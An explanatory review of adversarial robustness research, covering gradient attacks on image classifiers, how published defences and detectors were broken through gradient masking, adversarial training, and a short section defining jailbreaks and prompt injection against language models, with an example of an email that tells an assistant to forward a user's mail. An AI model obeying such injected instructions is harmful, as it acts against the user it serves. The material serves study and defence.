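# Attacks, Defences and Open Models in Adversarial Robustness Research

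## What are adversarial attacks, and what is an attacker assumed to know?

Adversarial robustness research studies inputs built to make machine-learning models fail, and ways to defend against them. A model is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, which a training procedure has tuned on examples. For example, a spam filter can let through an advertisement with a few misspelled words, an image classifier can label a photograph "ostrich" after changes too faint for a person to notice, and a chatbot can give an answer that its developer trained it to withhold. Researchers treat these as versions of one problem. They call the altered input an adversarial example and the method that produces it an adversarial attack.

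Interest in these failures is partly practical, since spammers and malware writers profit from them, and partly scientific. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) point out that classifiers with better-than-human accuracy on ordinary inputs can do no better than random guessing on altered ones, which suggests that they reach their answers differently from people. They also write that most papers that propose a defence are "quickly shown to be incorrect", which is why the field needs strict definitions.

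### The formal definition

Take an image classifier f. Its input x is a list of numbers: a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, with three colour values per pixel, is a list of 3,072. Its output is a label, and y stands for the correct one. A quantity known as the loss, L, measures how far the output is from y. The loss is small when the classifier gives the correct label a high probability and large when it does not. Training changes the parameters to bring the loss down. An attacker leaves the parameters alone and changes the image to push the loss up, by looking for the perturbation δ that solves this problem:

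maximise L(f(x + δ), y) over all δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

Here ‖δ‖∞ is the largest change to any single number in the list, and ε is a limit the researcher sets beforehand. The attack succeeds if the classifier mislabels x + δ. The classifier's robust accuracy for that ε is the share of images it still labels correctly when the researcher runs the attack on a whole test set.

Without the limit the problem would be trivial, because an attacker could replace a picture of a cat with one of a dog, and the label "dog" would then be right. Researchers assume, as Carlini and colleagues spell out, that changes this small do not alter what the picture shows. For images with colour values on a scale from 0 to 1, researchers often set ε to 8/255, so that each value can move by at most 8 of its 255 steps. For other problems, they can cap the overall distance between the two images or the number of values that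 change. For a malicious program, the size of the change may hardly matter, since the attacker needs a file that still does its damage.

### A classifier simple enough to attack by hand

A linear classifier multiplies each of its 3,072 inputs by a weight, adds up the products, and answers "cat" if the total is above zero and "dog" if it is below. Suppose that every weight is either +0.01 or −0.01, and that the attacker wants to drag down the score of a cat picture with ε = 8/255, about 0.031. The best move is to lower an input by ε wherever its weight is positive and raise it by ε wherever its weight is negative. Each change lowers the score by only about 0.0003. But all 3,072 changes push the same way, and together they move the score by ε times the sum of the absolute weights:

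8/255 × 3,072 × 0.01 ≈ 0.96

A picture that started with a score of 0.9, which a standard logistic model would convert into a 71% probability of "cat", ends at about −0.06 and is classified as a dog. No colour value has moved by more than about 3% of its range, and a person would see the same picture. The shift is slightly smaller if some values are already at pure black or full brightness and cannot go further. Random noise of the same size typically moves the score by only about 0.017, some 55 times less, because 3,072 changes with random signs mostly cancel.

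Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) made this argument in general form in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. If each of n inputs changes by at most ε and the weights have average size m, the score can move by ε × m × n, which grows with the number of inputs. They tested this on a logistic classifier that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s. At ε = 0.25, its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99%, though the changes to the images, while visible, left the digits easy to read.

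They also argued that neural networks fail for the same reason, because networks behave almost linearly. This claim is less well supported. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the assumption directly and found that the path from an image to its adversarial version crosses many separate linear pieces of the network, whereas the theory requires it to stay within roughly one. The arithmetic above proves that linearity is enough to produce adversarial examples, but linearity may not be why deep networks have them.

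### Gradient attacks, in one step and in many

A deep network has no single list of weights for an attacker to read off, but it does have a gradient. The gradient of the loss with respect to the image, written ∇ₓL, is a list of 3,072 slopes, one per input, each giving how fast the loss would rise if that input increased a little. Backpropagation, the algorithm behind the training of networks, computes it cheaply. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) of Goodfellow and colleagues treats these slopes much as the worked example treated the weights, and moves every input by the full ε in whichever direction raises the loss:

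x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(f(x), y))

One step is enough if the loss keeps rising in a straight line all the way to the limit. Often it bends. Projected gradient descent (PGD) therefore takes many smaller steps of size α and recomputes the gradient after each:

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(f(xₜ), y)))

The symbol Π stands for projection: if a value moves more than ε from the original, the attack moves it back to the edge of the permitted range. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) started each run from a random point inside the range and took steps of 2 within a limit of 8, on the 0–255 pixel scale. They attacked a network that classified images from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. They had already made the network more robust through adversarial training, which means training it on attacks generated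 against itself. Its accuracy was 87.3% on unaltered images, 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty steps.

These measurements used the same network with different attacks. Robust accuracy measured by running attacks is therefore an upper bound, which a better attack may lower. How close PGD comes to the true worst case is an empirical question. Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starting points on several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better, but allowed that such attacks might miss isolated perturbations with higher loss.

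### Why ordinary accuracy tests miss the problem

An ordinary accuracy test averages over a sample, on the assumption that the data a classifier receives in use will resemble the data its designer collected. Biggio, Fumera and Roli (2014), in *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack*, explain that an adversary violates this assumption because she chooses her inputs after studying the classifier. Testing on more random inputs does not help much. Carlini and colleagues calculate that if a system fails one time in a billion, a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of catching a failure, yet an attacker who searches for the failing input may find it.

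Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, compared random noise with adversarial changes to images of handwritten digits. When random noise made the digits almost unreadable to people, the classifier still got 51% right. Adversarial changes about one-sixteenth as large reduced its accuracy to zero. A classifier's average performance under random noise is easy to estimate from a few hundred samples, but its worst performance over all permitted perturbations is usually too hard to compute, so researchers estimate it with the strongest attacks they can devise.

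### Threat models and Kerckhoffs's principle

"Strongest" only has meaning relative to stated rules. A threat model specifies what the attacker wants, knows and can change. The attacker may want any wrong label, one particular wrong label or, in the case of a malware writer, only for a malicious file to be labelled harmless. In the problem above, the attacker can change every input by up to ε. Carlini and colleagues hold both defenders and attackers to the threat model. A defence with no definite claim is impossible to refute, and an attack that exceeds the stated limit may be informative but does not count as a break.

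An attacker with white-box access can read the model's parameters and compute gradients. One with black-box access can only send inputs and see outputs, which may be full probabilities or just a label. Intermediate cases are common, such as knowing the type of model but not its weights. An attacker probably always knows something about the model. Biggio and Roli (2017) observe in *Wild Patterns* that anyone attacking an animal classifier already knows it was trained on pictures of animals.

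Security engineers plan for an attacker who knows the design, and let security depend only on a small key, a principle Auguste Kerckhoffs set out for ciphers in 1883. Carlini and colleagues apply it to machine learning, arguing that it is unreasonable to expect a defence algorithm to stay secret. They let the defender keep some information back if it passes two tests: the defender can replace it easily after a leak, and the attacker cannot work it out from the system's responses. Random numbers drawn afresh for every input pass both tests, but a fixed random vector added to every output fails the second, because an attacker can compare outputs and subtract it. A large model's weights do poorly on the first test, since replacing them means training the model again.

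Hiding a model's weights still gives it some protection. When Mądry and colleagues built their seven-step attack on a separately trained copy of the network and then applied it to the original, accuracy was 64.2%, against 50.0% when they attacked the original directly. Hiding the weights therefore preserved about 14 points of accuracy in this test, against an attacker who never queried the target. There is still good reason to test in the white-box setting, because a model that withstands an attacker with full knowledge will also withstand one with less, but the reverse does not follow.

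Evtimov, Cui and colleagues (2020) raise a serious objection to the ε limit itself. In *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World*, they examined deployed systems with millions of users and concluded that most relevant attackers cannot make tiny pixel-level changes and have no reason to confine themselves to them. An attacker can instead project a fake stop sign onto a road, for example. They advise making every route into the system difficult enough to exploit that an attack is not worthwhile. Carlini and colleagues concede that the small-perturbation model is a poor match for real threats, but argue that a system which fails even this narrow test will almost certainly fail broader ones. That justifies using the test to reject defences, but the test gives little help to a company deciding what to protect first.

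### From spam filters to neural networks

Most of these questions arose for spam filters before they arose for image classifiers. Early text filters worked well until spammers learned to break up incriminating words with punctuation and pad messages with innocent ones. Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, modelled this as a game in which the spammer gains by passing the filter, loses something with each alteration, and must keep the message clear enough to sell the product. They computed the spammer's best disguise against a given filter, and then a filter that anticipates that disguise. Their model assumed that each side knew the other's parameters. A year later Lowd and Meek, in *Adversarial Learning*, called perfect knowledge of the classifier unrealistic and gave efficient methods for learning enough about a linear filter to attack it.

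In 2005 spammers began to put their text inside images, where text filters could not read it. Filter designers responded with signatures of known spam images and software that extracts text from images, and spammers then added random noise to the images. Biggio and Roli call this a reactive arms race, in which each side responds to the other's last move. In a proactive arms race, the designer simulates attacks before releasing the system, fixes the weaknesses they expose, and repeats. Its advocates claim only that this slows the reactive race by making each new attack harder to find.

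In 2013, Nedim Šrndić and Pavel Laskov reported that their most aggressive evasion strategy worked on only 0.025% of malicious files against a nonlinear version of their malicious-PDF detector. Biggio and Roli later explained that the strategy suited linear classifiers and was too simple for this one. That same year, Šrndić and Laskov worked with Biggio, Corona and colleagues on *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, which instead followed the gradient of a detector's score. The attacker could add keywords to a file but not remove any, since removal might corrupt it. Five to ten additions almost always defeated a linear detector. A neural network initially resisted the attack because its score was nearly flat for most malicious files, so the gradient gave no direction to follow. Adding a second term to the attack, which made files more like legitimate ones, got around this.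 Attackers without access to the detector's parameters trained a stand-in on 100 files labelled with the detector's verdicts, and did only slightly worse.

In 2013, Szegedy and colleagues searched for the smallest change to an image that would alter the label a deep network gave it. According to Biggio and Roli, the team was trying to see what such networks had learned, and expected visible changes to the object or its background. Instead, the changes were almost imperceptible. The team called the altered images adversarial examples and noticed that many of them also fooled a second network trained on different images, an effect now known as transfer. Later researchers often kept looking for the smallest change, which Biggio and Roli consider a mistake in security work because a real attacker has no reason to keep the change small. The attacker will use as much change as the limit allows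 to make the network as confident as possible in its error.

### Jailbreaks, prompt injection and open weights

Language models take text as input, and there is no obvious way to measure how small a change to text is. Researchers studying these models are more often concerned with forbidden actions than with wrong labels. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse. A user might set a request for weapon-making instructions in a fictional scene, or append a string of characters found by a search procedure. Developers defend against jailbreaks with safeguards, which include both the model's training and the filters and monitoring around it.

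In a prompt injection, the user is usually the victim. The attacker hides instructions in material that the model will read, such as a web page or an email, to make it act against the user's intent. For example, a user might ask an assistant to summarise their emails, one of which contains an instruction to forward the rest to a stranger. The attack is possible because the model receives the user's instructions and the outside material as one stream of text.

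An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download. Its training data and code may remain secret, so many people object when companies call such a model open-source. In the stricter sense, that term also requires the training code, adequate information about the data, and a licence to use, study, modify and share all of it. A closed model's parameters stay with its developer, and others use it through a service. Outsiders therefore have black-box access, and the developer can log their queries, add filters and suspend their accounts. Open weights give everyone white-box access. They also let an attacker change f, whereas the definition of an attack given above allowed changes only to x.

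## How did attacks and defences on image classifiers drive each other?

### Defensive distillation

Defensive distillation, one of the best-known early defences for image classifiers, adapted a method for making networks smaller. In ordinary distillation, a small network learns from a large one's output probabilities instead of from labels alone. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, kept the two networks the same size and used the procedure to make the second less sensitive to small changes in its input. If the first network rates a badly written 7 as 60% "7" and 40% "1", the second learns that the two digits look alike, whereas the label "7" alone would train it to rate the image as 100% "7".

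The method relies on a setting called temperature. The last step of a classifier, softmax, converts a list of raw scores, known as logits and written Z, into probabilities:

probability of label i = exp(Zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(Zⱼ / T)

The temperature T is normally 1, and a higher value makes the probabilities more even. Papernot and colleagues trained both networks at temperatures of up to 100, then set T back to 1 for classifying new images. They showed that, for fixed logits, raising T makes the output less sensitive to small changes in the pixels. They expected the trained weights to preserve this low sensitivity after T went back to 1, but called this an intuition that needed further analysis.

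Their tests seemed to support this. They used their own attack, which makes large changes to a few pixels, up to 112 values per image, to produce a chosen wrong label. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, distillation at T = 100 cut the attack's success rate from 95.89% to 0.45%. On CIFAR-10 the rate fell from 87.89% to 5.11%. Accuracy on unaltered images fell by less than 1.4 points. The gradients almost disappeared, with an average size below 10⁻⁴⁰ on 7,908 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, compared with 8 images for the ordinary network.

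### How saturated outputs hid the gradient

The derivation assumed fixed logits, but training changes them. In *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) pointed out that a network whose logits are divided by 100 during training learns to make them about 100 times larger. They measured the average total size of the logits at 5.8 in an ordinary network and 482 in a distilled one. When T returns to 1, these larger logits enter the softmax undivided.

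In a classifier with two labels whose logits differ by 5, softmax gives the lower-scoring label a probability of about 0.0067, and that probability changes at a rate of about 0.0066 per unit change in the gap. Multiplying both logits by 100 widens the gap to 500 and reduces the probability to about 10⁻²¹⁷. The 32-bit arithmetic that networks commonly use cannot represent a positive number below about 10⁻⁴⁵, so the computer stores zero for both the probability and its slope. An attack that follows the slope then has no direction in which to change the image. But the label depends only on which logit is larger, and the multiplication does not change that, so the image is no further from being misclassified than before.

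Carlini and Wagner fixed this by dividing the logits by T again before computing the gradient. With this change and a simpler rule for choosing pixels, they got a distilled network to assign their target label to 96.4% of MNIST images, altering 4.7% of the pixels on average. The same attack succeeded 86% of the time on an ordinary network. They had tuned the attack for distilled networks, so the comparison is not quite fair, but it provides no evidence that distillation helped.

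In the same month, Papernot and McDaniel (2016) reported in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* that the defence still blocked FGSM, the one-step gradient attack. Carlini and Wagner accepted that it did so even with the logits divided by T, but could not explain why. This hardly matters for security, since an attacker can choose a different method.

### The Carlini–Wagner attack

A month later came a more general attack, in Carlini and Wagner's *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016). Where PGD looks for the highest loss within a fixed limit, the Carlini–Wagner attack searches for the smallest perturbation δ that produces a chosen wrong label t:

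minimise ‖δ‖₂² + c · f(x + δ), keeping every pixel value between 0 and 1

f(x′) = max( largest Z(x′)ᵢ with i ≠ t, minus Z(x′)ₜ ; −κ )

Here ‖δ‖₂² is the sum of the squared changes. The function f is positive while some other label has a higher logit than t, and falls to zero when t's logit equals the highest of the others. Setting κ above zero makes the search continue until t's logit exceeds every other by κ. The constant c sets the balance between keeping the change small and producing the wrong label, and the attack finds a suitable value by repeated trials.

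Because f uses logits, the search avoids the softmax, where distillation had made the gradient vanish. Carlini and Wagner chose f after comparing seven candidate functions. Among the worst was the loss that earlier attacks most often used, which was computed from probabilities. Its slope was around 2⁻²⁰ near the original image and 2⁻¹ near the adversarial one, so any c large enough to start the search was far too large by the end.

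This attack found adversarial examples for every distilled network and every image tested. The average change, measured as the straight-line distance between the original and altered images, was 2.2 on distilled MNIST networks and 1.76 on ordinary ones. On CIFAR-10, it was 0.60 on distilled networks and 0.33 on ordinary ones. Distillation therefore forced somewhat larger changes, but the temperature had no measurable effect on their size, with a correlation of −0.05 across networks trained at temperatures from 1 to 100. The older attack's success rate still fell steeply as the temperature rose, but only because it was a poor attack for these networks.

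Carlini and Wagner also broke distillation without using the distilled network's gradients. They attacked an ordinary network with a large κ, so that the network misclassified the altered images by a wide margin, and then gave the same images to a distilled network. At κ = 40, the distilled network misclassified practically all of them too. For images to transfer this way between two ordinary networks, κ = 20 was enough. Carlini and Wagner recommended that anyone proposing a defence attack it directly with a strong method and also show that such high-confidence images do not transfer to it. In the shorter paper, they had also said that designers should find out why an attack fails.

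Distillation made gradients useless to an attacker, but adversarial examples still existed, an effect now called gradient masking. The survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) classed distillation as gradient masking and noted that Papernot and colleagues had since extended the method to deal with its numerical instabilities.

### Ten detectors

Meanwhile, several teams had stopped trying to label adversarial images correctly and were instead building detectors to reject them. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) tested ten such detectors from seven papers. They considered an attacker who does not know about the detector, one who knows its type and training method, and one who also knows its parameters. Even against the first attacker, six of the ten were much less effective than their designers believed, mostly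 because the designers had tested them on weak attacks. One detector, which examined the network's inner layers, caught 99% of images made with simple methods. Against the Carlini–Wagner attack, the best version they could train caught 81% and also rejected 28% of normal images.

Some detectors did work against an unaware attacker. One was a second network trained to tell normal images from adversarial ones, and it caught 98% of Carlini–Wagner images on MNIST. But a detector of this kind is itself a model with gradients, so an informed attacker can treat the classifier and the detector as one larger classifier. Carlini and Wagner added "adversarial" as an eleventh label to the ten digits and gave it the score

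(D(x) + 1) × the largest of the ten logits

where D(x) is positive when the detector flags the image. A flagged image then gets "adversarial" as its top label, and an unflagged one gets a digit. Running the usual attack on this combined classifier, with a digit as the target, fools both parts at once. It succeeded every time, and the average change grew only from 2.05 to 2.31.

Another detector had picked up a quirk of the data. It used a statistical test that separated normal MNIST digits from adversarial ones very well, and its designers took the difference to be a property of adversarial examples. Carlini and Wagner traced the difference to the border of the image. MNIST digits are centred, so the outer pixels are almost always exactly zero, and typical attacks had put faint values there. The difference disappeared on CIFAR-10, which has no such border.

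The most resistant detector ran each image through the network 30 times, randomly switching off some of the neurons each time, and flagged the image if the answers varied. Carlini and Wagner first tried the eleventh-label method, but the detector still caught 60% of their images. They found that it calculated variation from probabilities, which again gave the search badly scaled gradients. So they dropped the combined classifier, sampled fixed patterns of switched-off neurons, and looked for an image that fooled the network under all of them. This worked 98% of the time. The changes to MNIST digits were almost visible. On CIFAR-10, the changes were about five times larger than without the defence, but still invisible.

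Carlini and Wagner considered this the only one of the ten they had not completely broken, and called randomisation the most promising direction for future work. They also asked designers to test on more than MNIST, to report how many normal images a detector rejects, and to show that an attacker who knows about the detector fails to evade it.

### Three ways to lose a gradient

Designers soon began testing their defences against stronger attacks, and the next defences seemed to withstand them. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences accepted at that year's ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. All nine were presented as robust to white-box attacks, but without a mathematical proof. Seven depended on gradient masking, and the researchers broke six of these completely and the seventh partly, keeping perturbations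 within each defence's own limit.

They found three causes of the masking. Some defences contain a step with no usable slope, such as rounding, which produces what the researchers call shattered gradients. Others add randomness, so the gradient computed on one run is misleading on the next. Still others pass the image through a long chain of computations before classifying it, and the gradient shrinks to nothing or explodes on the way back.

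Rounding pixel values can block PGD, although an attacker can get around it. Suppose a defence rounds each pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1, to the nearest multiple of 0.25 before the classifier receives it. A pixel at 0.40 becomes 0.50, and it still does if the attacker changes it to 0.39 or 0.41. Rounding has a slope of zero almost everywhere. Backpropagation multiplies the slopes of successive steps, so the gradient of the whole defended classifier is also zero, and PGD never changes the image.

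Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA) uses the real defence to compute the output and a smooth stand-in to compute the gradient. For rounding, the stand-in can be the function that leaves its input unchanged, whose slope is 1, because a rounded pixel stays close to the original. Suppose the score for the correct label rises by 2 for each unit of the rounded value. The true slope with respect to the pixel is 2 × 0 = 0, so the attacker can't tell which way to change the pixel. With the stand-in, the slope is 2 × 1 = 2, so the attacker lowers the pixel from 0.40. The score stays the same at 0.39 and 0.38. At 0.37 the pixel is below the threshold of 0.375, so the defence rounds it to 0.25 instead of 0.5, and the score drops by 0.5. The total change of 0.03 is within the usual limit of 8/255.

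The same arithmetic shows how little protection the rounding gave in the first place. Consider again a linear classifier with 3,072 inputs and weights of +0.01 or −0.01. If the pixel values are evenly spread, only about one in eight lies close enough to a threshold to cross it in the direction the attacker wants. But each of those jumps by 0.25, eight times the limit, and the total shift in the score is

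3,072 × 1/8 × 0.25 × 0.01 = 0.96

which is the same as without rounding. The defence removed the gradient and left the weakness as it was.

Athalye and colleagues used this stand-in against two defences, one that rounded pixel values and one that applied JPEG compression. For other steps, they wrote a closer approximation. Because the gradients were slightly wrong, the attack usually needed more iterations. Using the stand-in to compute the output as well worked far worse or not at all, presumably because the attacker was then optimising against a different classifier from the one under attack.

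Against randomness they used Expectation over Transformation (EOT), a technique from Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues' *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2017). It had a different purpose there: to make adversarial images that keep working when the angle or viewpoint changes. If t is a random transformation, the attacker wants an image that raises the loss on average over all possible t. The gradient of an average is the average of the gradients, so a sample of k transformations gives an estimate:

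gradient ≈ (1/k) × Σ ∇ₓL(f(tᵢ(x)), y)

Expectation over Transformation (EOT) averages gradients over random draws, so effects specific to one draw tend to cancel, leaving the direction that hurts the classifier under most draws. Ten draws per step were enough against a defence that randomly switched off neurons. Its designers had tested it with a single gradient step. The designers of another defence, which resized and padded each image at random, had dismissed an attack over a large number of patterns as "computationally impossible". EOT does not need to try every pattern, and it reduced their classifier's accuracy to zero even when an attack counted as successful only if the classifier was wrong in all ten random runs.

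The table gives the accuracy of several of these defences under the strongest attack their designers reported and under the adapted attacks of Athalye and colleagues.

| Defence | Images | Designers' attack | Adapted attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input transformations, strongest version | ImageNet | over 60% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend, which moves an image towards more typical ones | CIFAR-10 | 46% | 9% |
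| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10 | 50% | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 80% | 30% |

(ImageNet is a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes.) Defense-GAN replaces an image with the nearest one that a generative network can produce. An attack partially broke this defence, succeeding 45% of the time on MNIST.

Thermometer encoding is the most instructive of these. It writes each pixel value as a row of ones and zeros, with more ones for a brighter pixel. Its designers accepted the linearity argument of Goodfellow and colleagues, and meant the encoding to make the network less linear. In their own tests, the version with adversarial training kept 80% accuracy under a white-box attack, but only 67% on adversarial images transferred from a different network. An attacker with full access should do at least as well as one without, so the white-box attack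 must have been failing for some reason other than the network's robustness. Under BPDA the same version kept 30%, whereas adversarial training without the encoding kept 47%. The encoding had made the network less robust because it had trained on examples from a weak attack.

### Adaptive tests that were too weak

Researchers quickly learned to test each defence with an adaptive attack, meaning one designed for that particular defence. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues reported in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) that almost no defence papers did this in 2017, a third did in 2018 and nearly all did by 2020. They also attacked thirteen recent defences from ICLR and two other leading conferences and broke every one, although almost all had already been tested with adaptive attacks. Most turned out to be no more robust than an undefended network. The researchers who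 had proposed the defences acknowledged that the attacks worked in twelve of the cases, and those behind the thirteenth did not reply.

Tramèr and colleagues selected the thirteen papers to cover a range of ideas, so the failure of all thirteen defences does not show how often defences fail in general. They reported every defence they had initially selected, so the result does not come from leaving out the ones that held. They claim that the published tests had not shown that the techniques improve robustness, but stress that some might do so in another form.

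The successful attacks needed no new techniques and were consistently simpler than those in the original papers. Many designers had reused an attack that broke an earlier defence, such as one using BPDA, without checking whether it suited their own. Others had used a loss that did not measure whether the attack succeeded. Suppose an attacker must fool both a classifier and a detector, and maximises the sum of a score for each. The search can keep raising the sum by making the classifier more confident in a wrong label while the detector still flags the image. In that case, even a perfect optimiser would fail. Tramèr and colleagues call such a loss inconsistent and recommend finding a different objective. For many detectors, they altered the attacked image until its values in an inner layer of the network matched those of a normal image from another class. A detector that relies on that layer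 then has little information to distinguish the two.

One of the thirteen defences, k-Winners-Take-All, masked gradients on purpose, two years after the ICLR study. It keeps only the k largest values in each layer of the network and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change in the image alters which values survive, so the output changes abruptly and its slope is a poor guide to the effect of a larger change. Tramèr and colleagues found that black-box attacks sometimes did better than gradient attacks on functions like this. They concluded that designing an adaptive attack always takes judgement about the particular defence and cannot be automated.

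### Broken defences since 2020

Some later defences failed for more basic reasons. The designers of SABRE, a defence published with no analysis of adaptive attacks, claimed to have cut the success rate of the best attacks on CIFAR-10 from 29% to 11% at a perturbation limit of 8/255. They also reported higher accuracy under attack than without one, which should have raised suspicion. *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (2024) traced the result to a bug in the evaluation, and correcting one line of code raised the attack's success rate to 100%. The designers then changed the defence three times, adding components that their original paper had not described. Each new version had its own bug, and small edits to the code broke the defence again.

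Ensemble Everything Everywhere was a more serious proposal. It combines predictions from a network's intermediate layers on an image at several noisy resolutions, and had resisted several leading attacks. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, found that the noise and the way it combined the layers masked the gradients. Standard adaptive methods cut its accuracy from 62% to 11% on CIFAR-10, and from 48% to 14% on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. A bug in the first version of their own evaluation had produced perturbations ten times larger than the limit allowed, so they corrected it and revised their claims. A reported break needs checking as much as a reported defence, but it is easier to check because anyone can measure the perturbation and look at the label.

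By 2026, designers were more likely to publish attacks that weaken their own defences. *Backdoor as Probe* (2026) proposes a defence for CLIP, a model that matches images with text, and tests it with an attack that tries to fool the model while keeping the detector's response low. When the attack gave the detector a weight of 0.1, accuracy on ImageNet fell from 39.6% to 27.2%. The undefended model scored 0.3% under the same attack. At a weight of 1, accuracy rose back to 34.7% because too much of the optimisation now went into avoiding detection. The 27.2% result therefore depends on how well the designers tuned their attack. They also used a two-part objective, which Tramèr and colleagues advise against where a simpler one will do, so an outside team might well reduce accuracy further.

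### Better tests, and sometimes better defences

Each round of attacks improved how defences were tested. In 2015, researchers could publish a defence after it withstood one existing attack, but by 2020 they were expected to try to break it themselves. Attack methods also accumulated, since BPDA and EOT work on many defences besides those that prompted them.

Defences did not accumulate as attacks did. In 2017, Carlini and Wagner singled out randomisation as the most promising defence, and within a year Athalye and colleagues had reduced the accuracy of two randomised defences to zero. They also found that combining PixelDefend with adversarial training was no better than adversarial training alone. Part of the reason, as Athalye and colleagues describe, is that an attacker needs only one method that works, while a defender has to show that none does. A designer learns from a successful attack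 which gap to close, but learns little about the others. In May 2026, *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* still found no defence that combined scalability, proven guarantees and practical robustness to the attacks that matter for deployed models that handle both images and text.

Adversarial training is the main exception. It uses attacks more directly than any other defence, so a stronger attack can produce a more robust network. However, Tramèr and colleagues found that many designers who added adversarial training to their own defence generated the training examples with an attack that the defence already blocked. The result was less robust than adversarial training alone.

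## Which image defences have held up, and how much protection do they give?

Two kinds of image defence, adversarial training and certified defences, have survived repeated attack. In 2017, Mądry and colleagues reported that their adversarially trained network kept 45.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under their strongest attack. RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests defences with a standard set of four attacks called AutoAttack, listed the network at 44.04% in late 2020. Three years of better attacks had lowered its accuracy by less than two points, while reducing the accuracy of many other published defences to almost zero. A certified defence comes with a proof that no attack can break it within a specified limit.

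### How adversarial training works

Ordinary training looks for weights θ that make the loss small on average over the training images. Adversarial training looks for weights that keep the loss small after an attacker has made the worst permitted change to each image:

minimise over θ: average over (x, y) of [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

The inner maximisation represents the attacker, who looks for the permitted perturbation that gives the highest loss, and the outer minimisation is ordinary training on the resulting images. A network that brought the whole expression close to zero would resist every permitted perturbation, however the attacker found it. Mądry and colleagues approximated the inner maximum with PGD.

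Consider one training step on a photograph of a cat. Holding the weights fixed, the procedure first runs seven steps of PGD from a random starting point within the limit. Next, the procedure computes the loss on the altered image, with "cat" still as the correct label, and takes the gradient with respect to the weights instead of the pixels. Finally, it changes the weights slightly to lower that loss:

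θ ← θ − η · ∇_θ L(f_θ(x + δ*), y)

Here δ* is the perturbation that PGD found, and η sets the size of the weight update. PGD then computes a new attack on the next images, using the updated weights. Danskin's theorem, a result from optimisation, justifies using the gradient at δ* alone if δ* is the true maximum and the loss is smooth. Neither condition quite holds for these networks, but Mądry and colleagues found that the loss under attack still fell steadily.

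Training needs newly generated attacks because an adversarial image works best against the weights it was made for. When Mądry and colleagues built PGD images against an ordinarily trained copy of their network, the robust network still classified 86.0% of them correctly, compared with 87.3% of unaltered images. A fixed set of adversarial images, prepared before training, would soon become just as harmless, and the network would not be trained against the attacks that still worked.

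The attacks used in training also have to be strong. Networks that Mądry and colleagues trained on one-step FGSM images at ε = 8/255 learned to handle the narrow range of images that FGSM produces, but had no robustness to PGD. One-step attacks are still attractive because they need less computation. According to Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, a training iteration with a ten-step attack takes nine times as much computation as an ordinary one. Researchers therefore keep trying to make faster methods reliable. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) describes a fast method whose robustness collapsed in half of its training runs. With an added safeguard, the method avoided collapse in all four runs and reached 50.45% accuracy under AutoAttack on a small network.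 A multi-step method did better, but took several times as much computation.

Robustness also depends on network size. A robust classifier has to keep the whole ε-sized region around each image on the correct side of the boundary between classes, which can require a more complex boundary than separating the images alone. Some of the smaller networks that Mądry and colleagues trained against PGD assigned every image to the same class, although they could learn the task from unaltered images.

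### Why robustness costs ordinary accuracy

With ordinary training, the network that scored 87.3% would have reached 95.2%. A linear classifier shows where some of this loss can come from. Suppose that all 3,072 colour values are slightly brighter in cat pictures, by 4/255 above the halfway point between cats and dogs, and that every weight is 0.01. Each value is a faint clue, but together they move the score of a cat picture towards "cat" by

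3,072 × 4/255 × 0.01 ≈ 0.48

An attacker with ε = 8/255 can lower the score by 0.96, to −0.48, so that the classifier labels the cat a dog. Under this attack the faint clues point to the wrong answer, so adversarial training reduces their weights. The classifier then relies on larger differences and loses whatever accuracy the faint ones added on unaltered images. The review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) describes a similar pattern in deep networks, where those trained on PGD attacks tend to use only features that correlate strongly with the correct label.

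Designers can choose how much accuracy to give up. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (2019) splits the robust error into natural error, on images that the classifier gets wrong without any attack, and boundary error, on images that it gets right until an attacker alters them. For the network of Mądry and colleagues, the natural error was 12.7% and the boundary error at least 41.5%. The method proposed in the paper, TRADES, gives each kind of error its own term in the training loss:

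L(f(x), y) + β · max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of D(p(x), p(x + δ))

Here p(x) is the network's list of probabilities for the image, and D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much two such lists differ. The first term rewards correct answers on unaltered images, and the second penalises any change in the answer under attack. A larger β gives the second term more weight.

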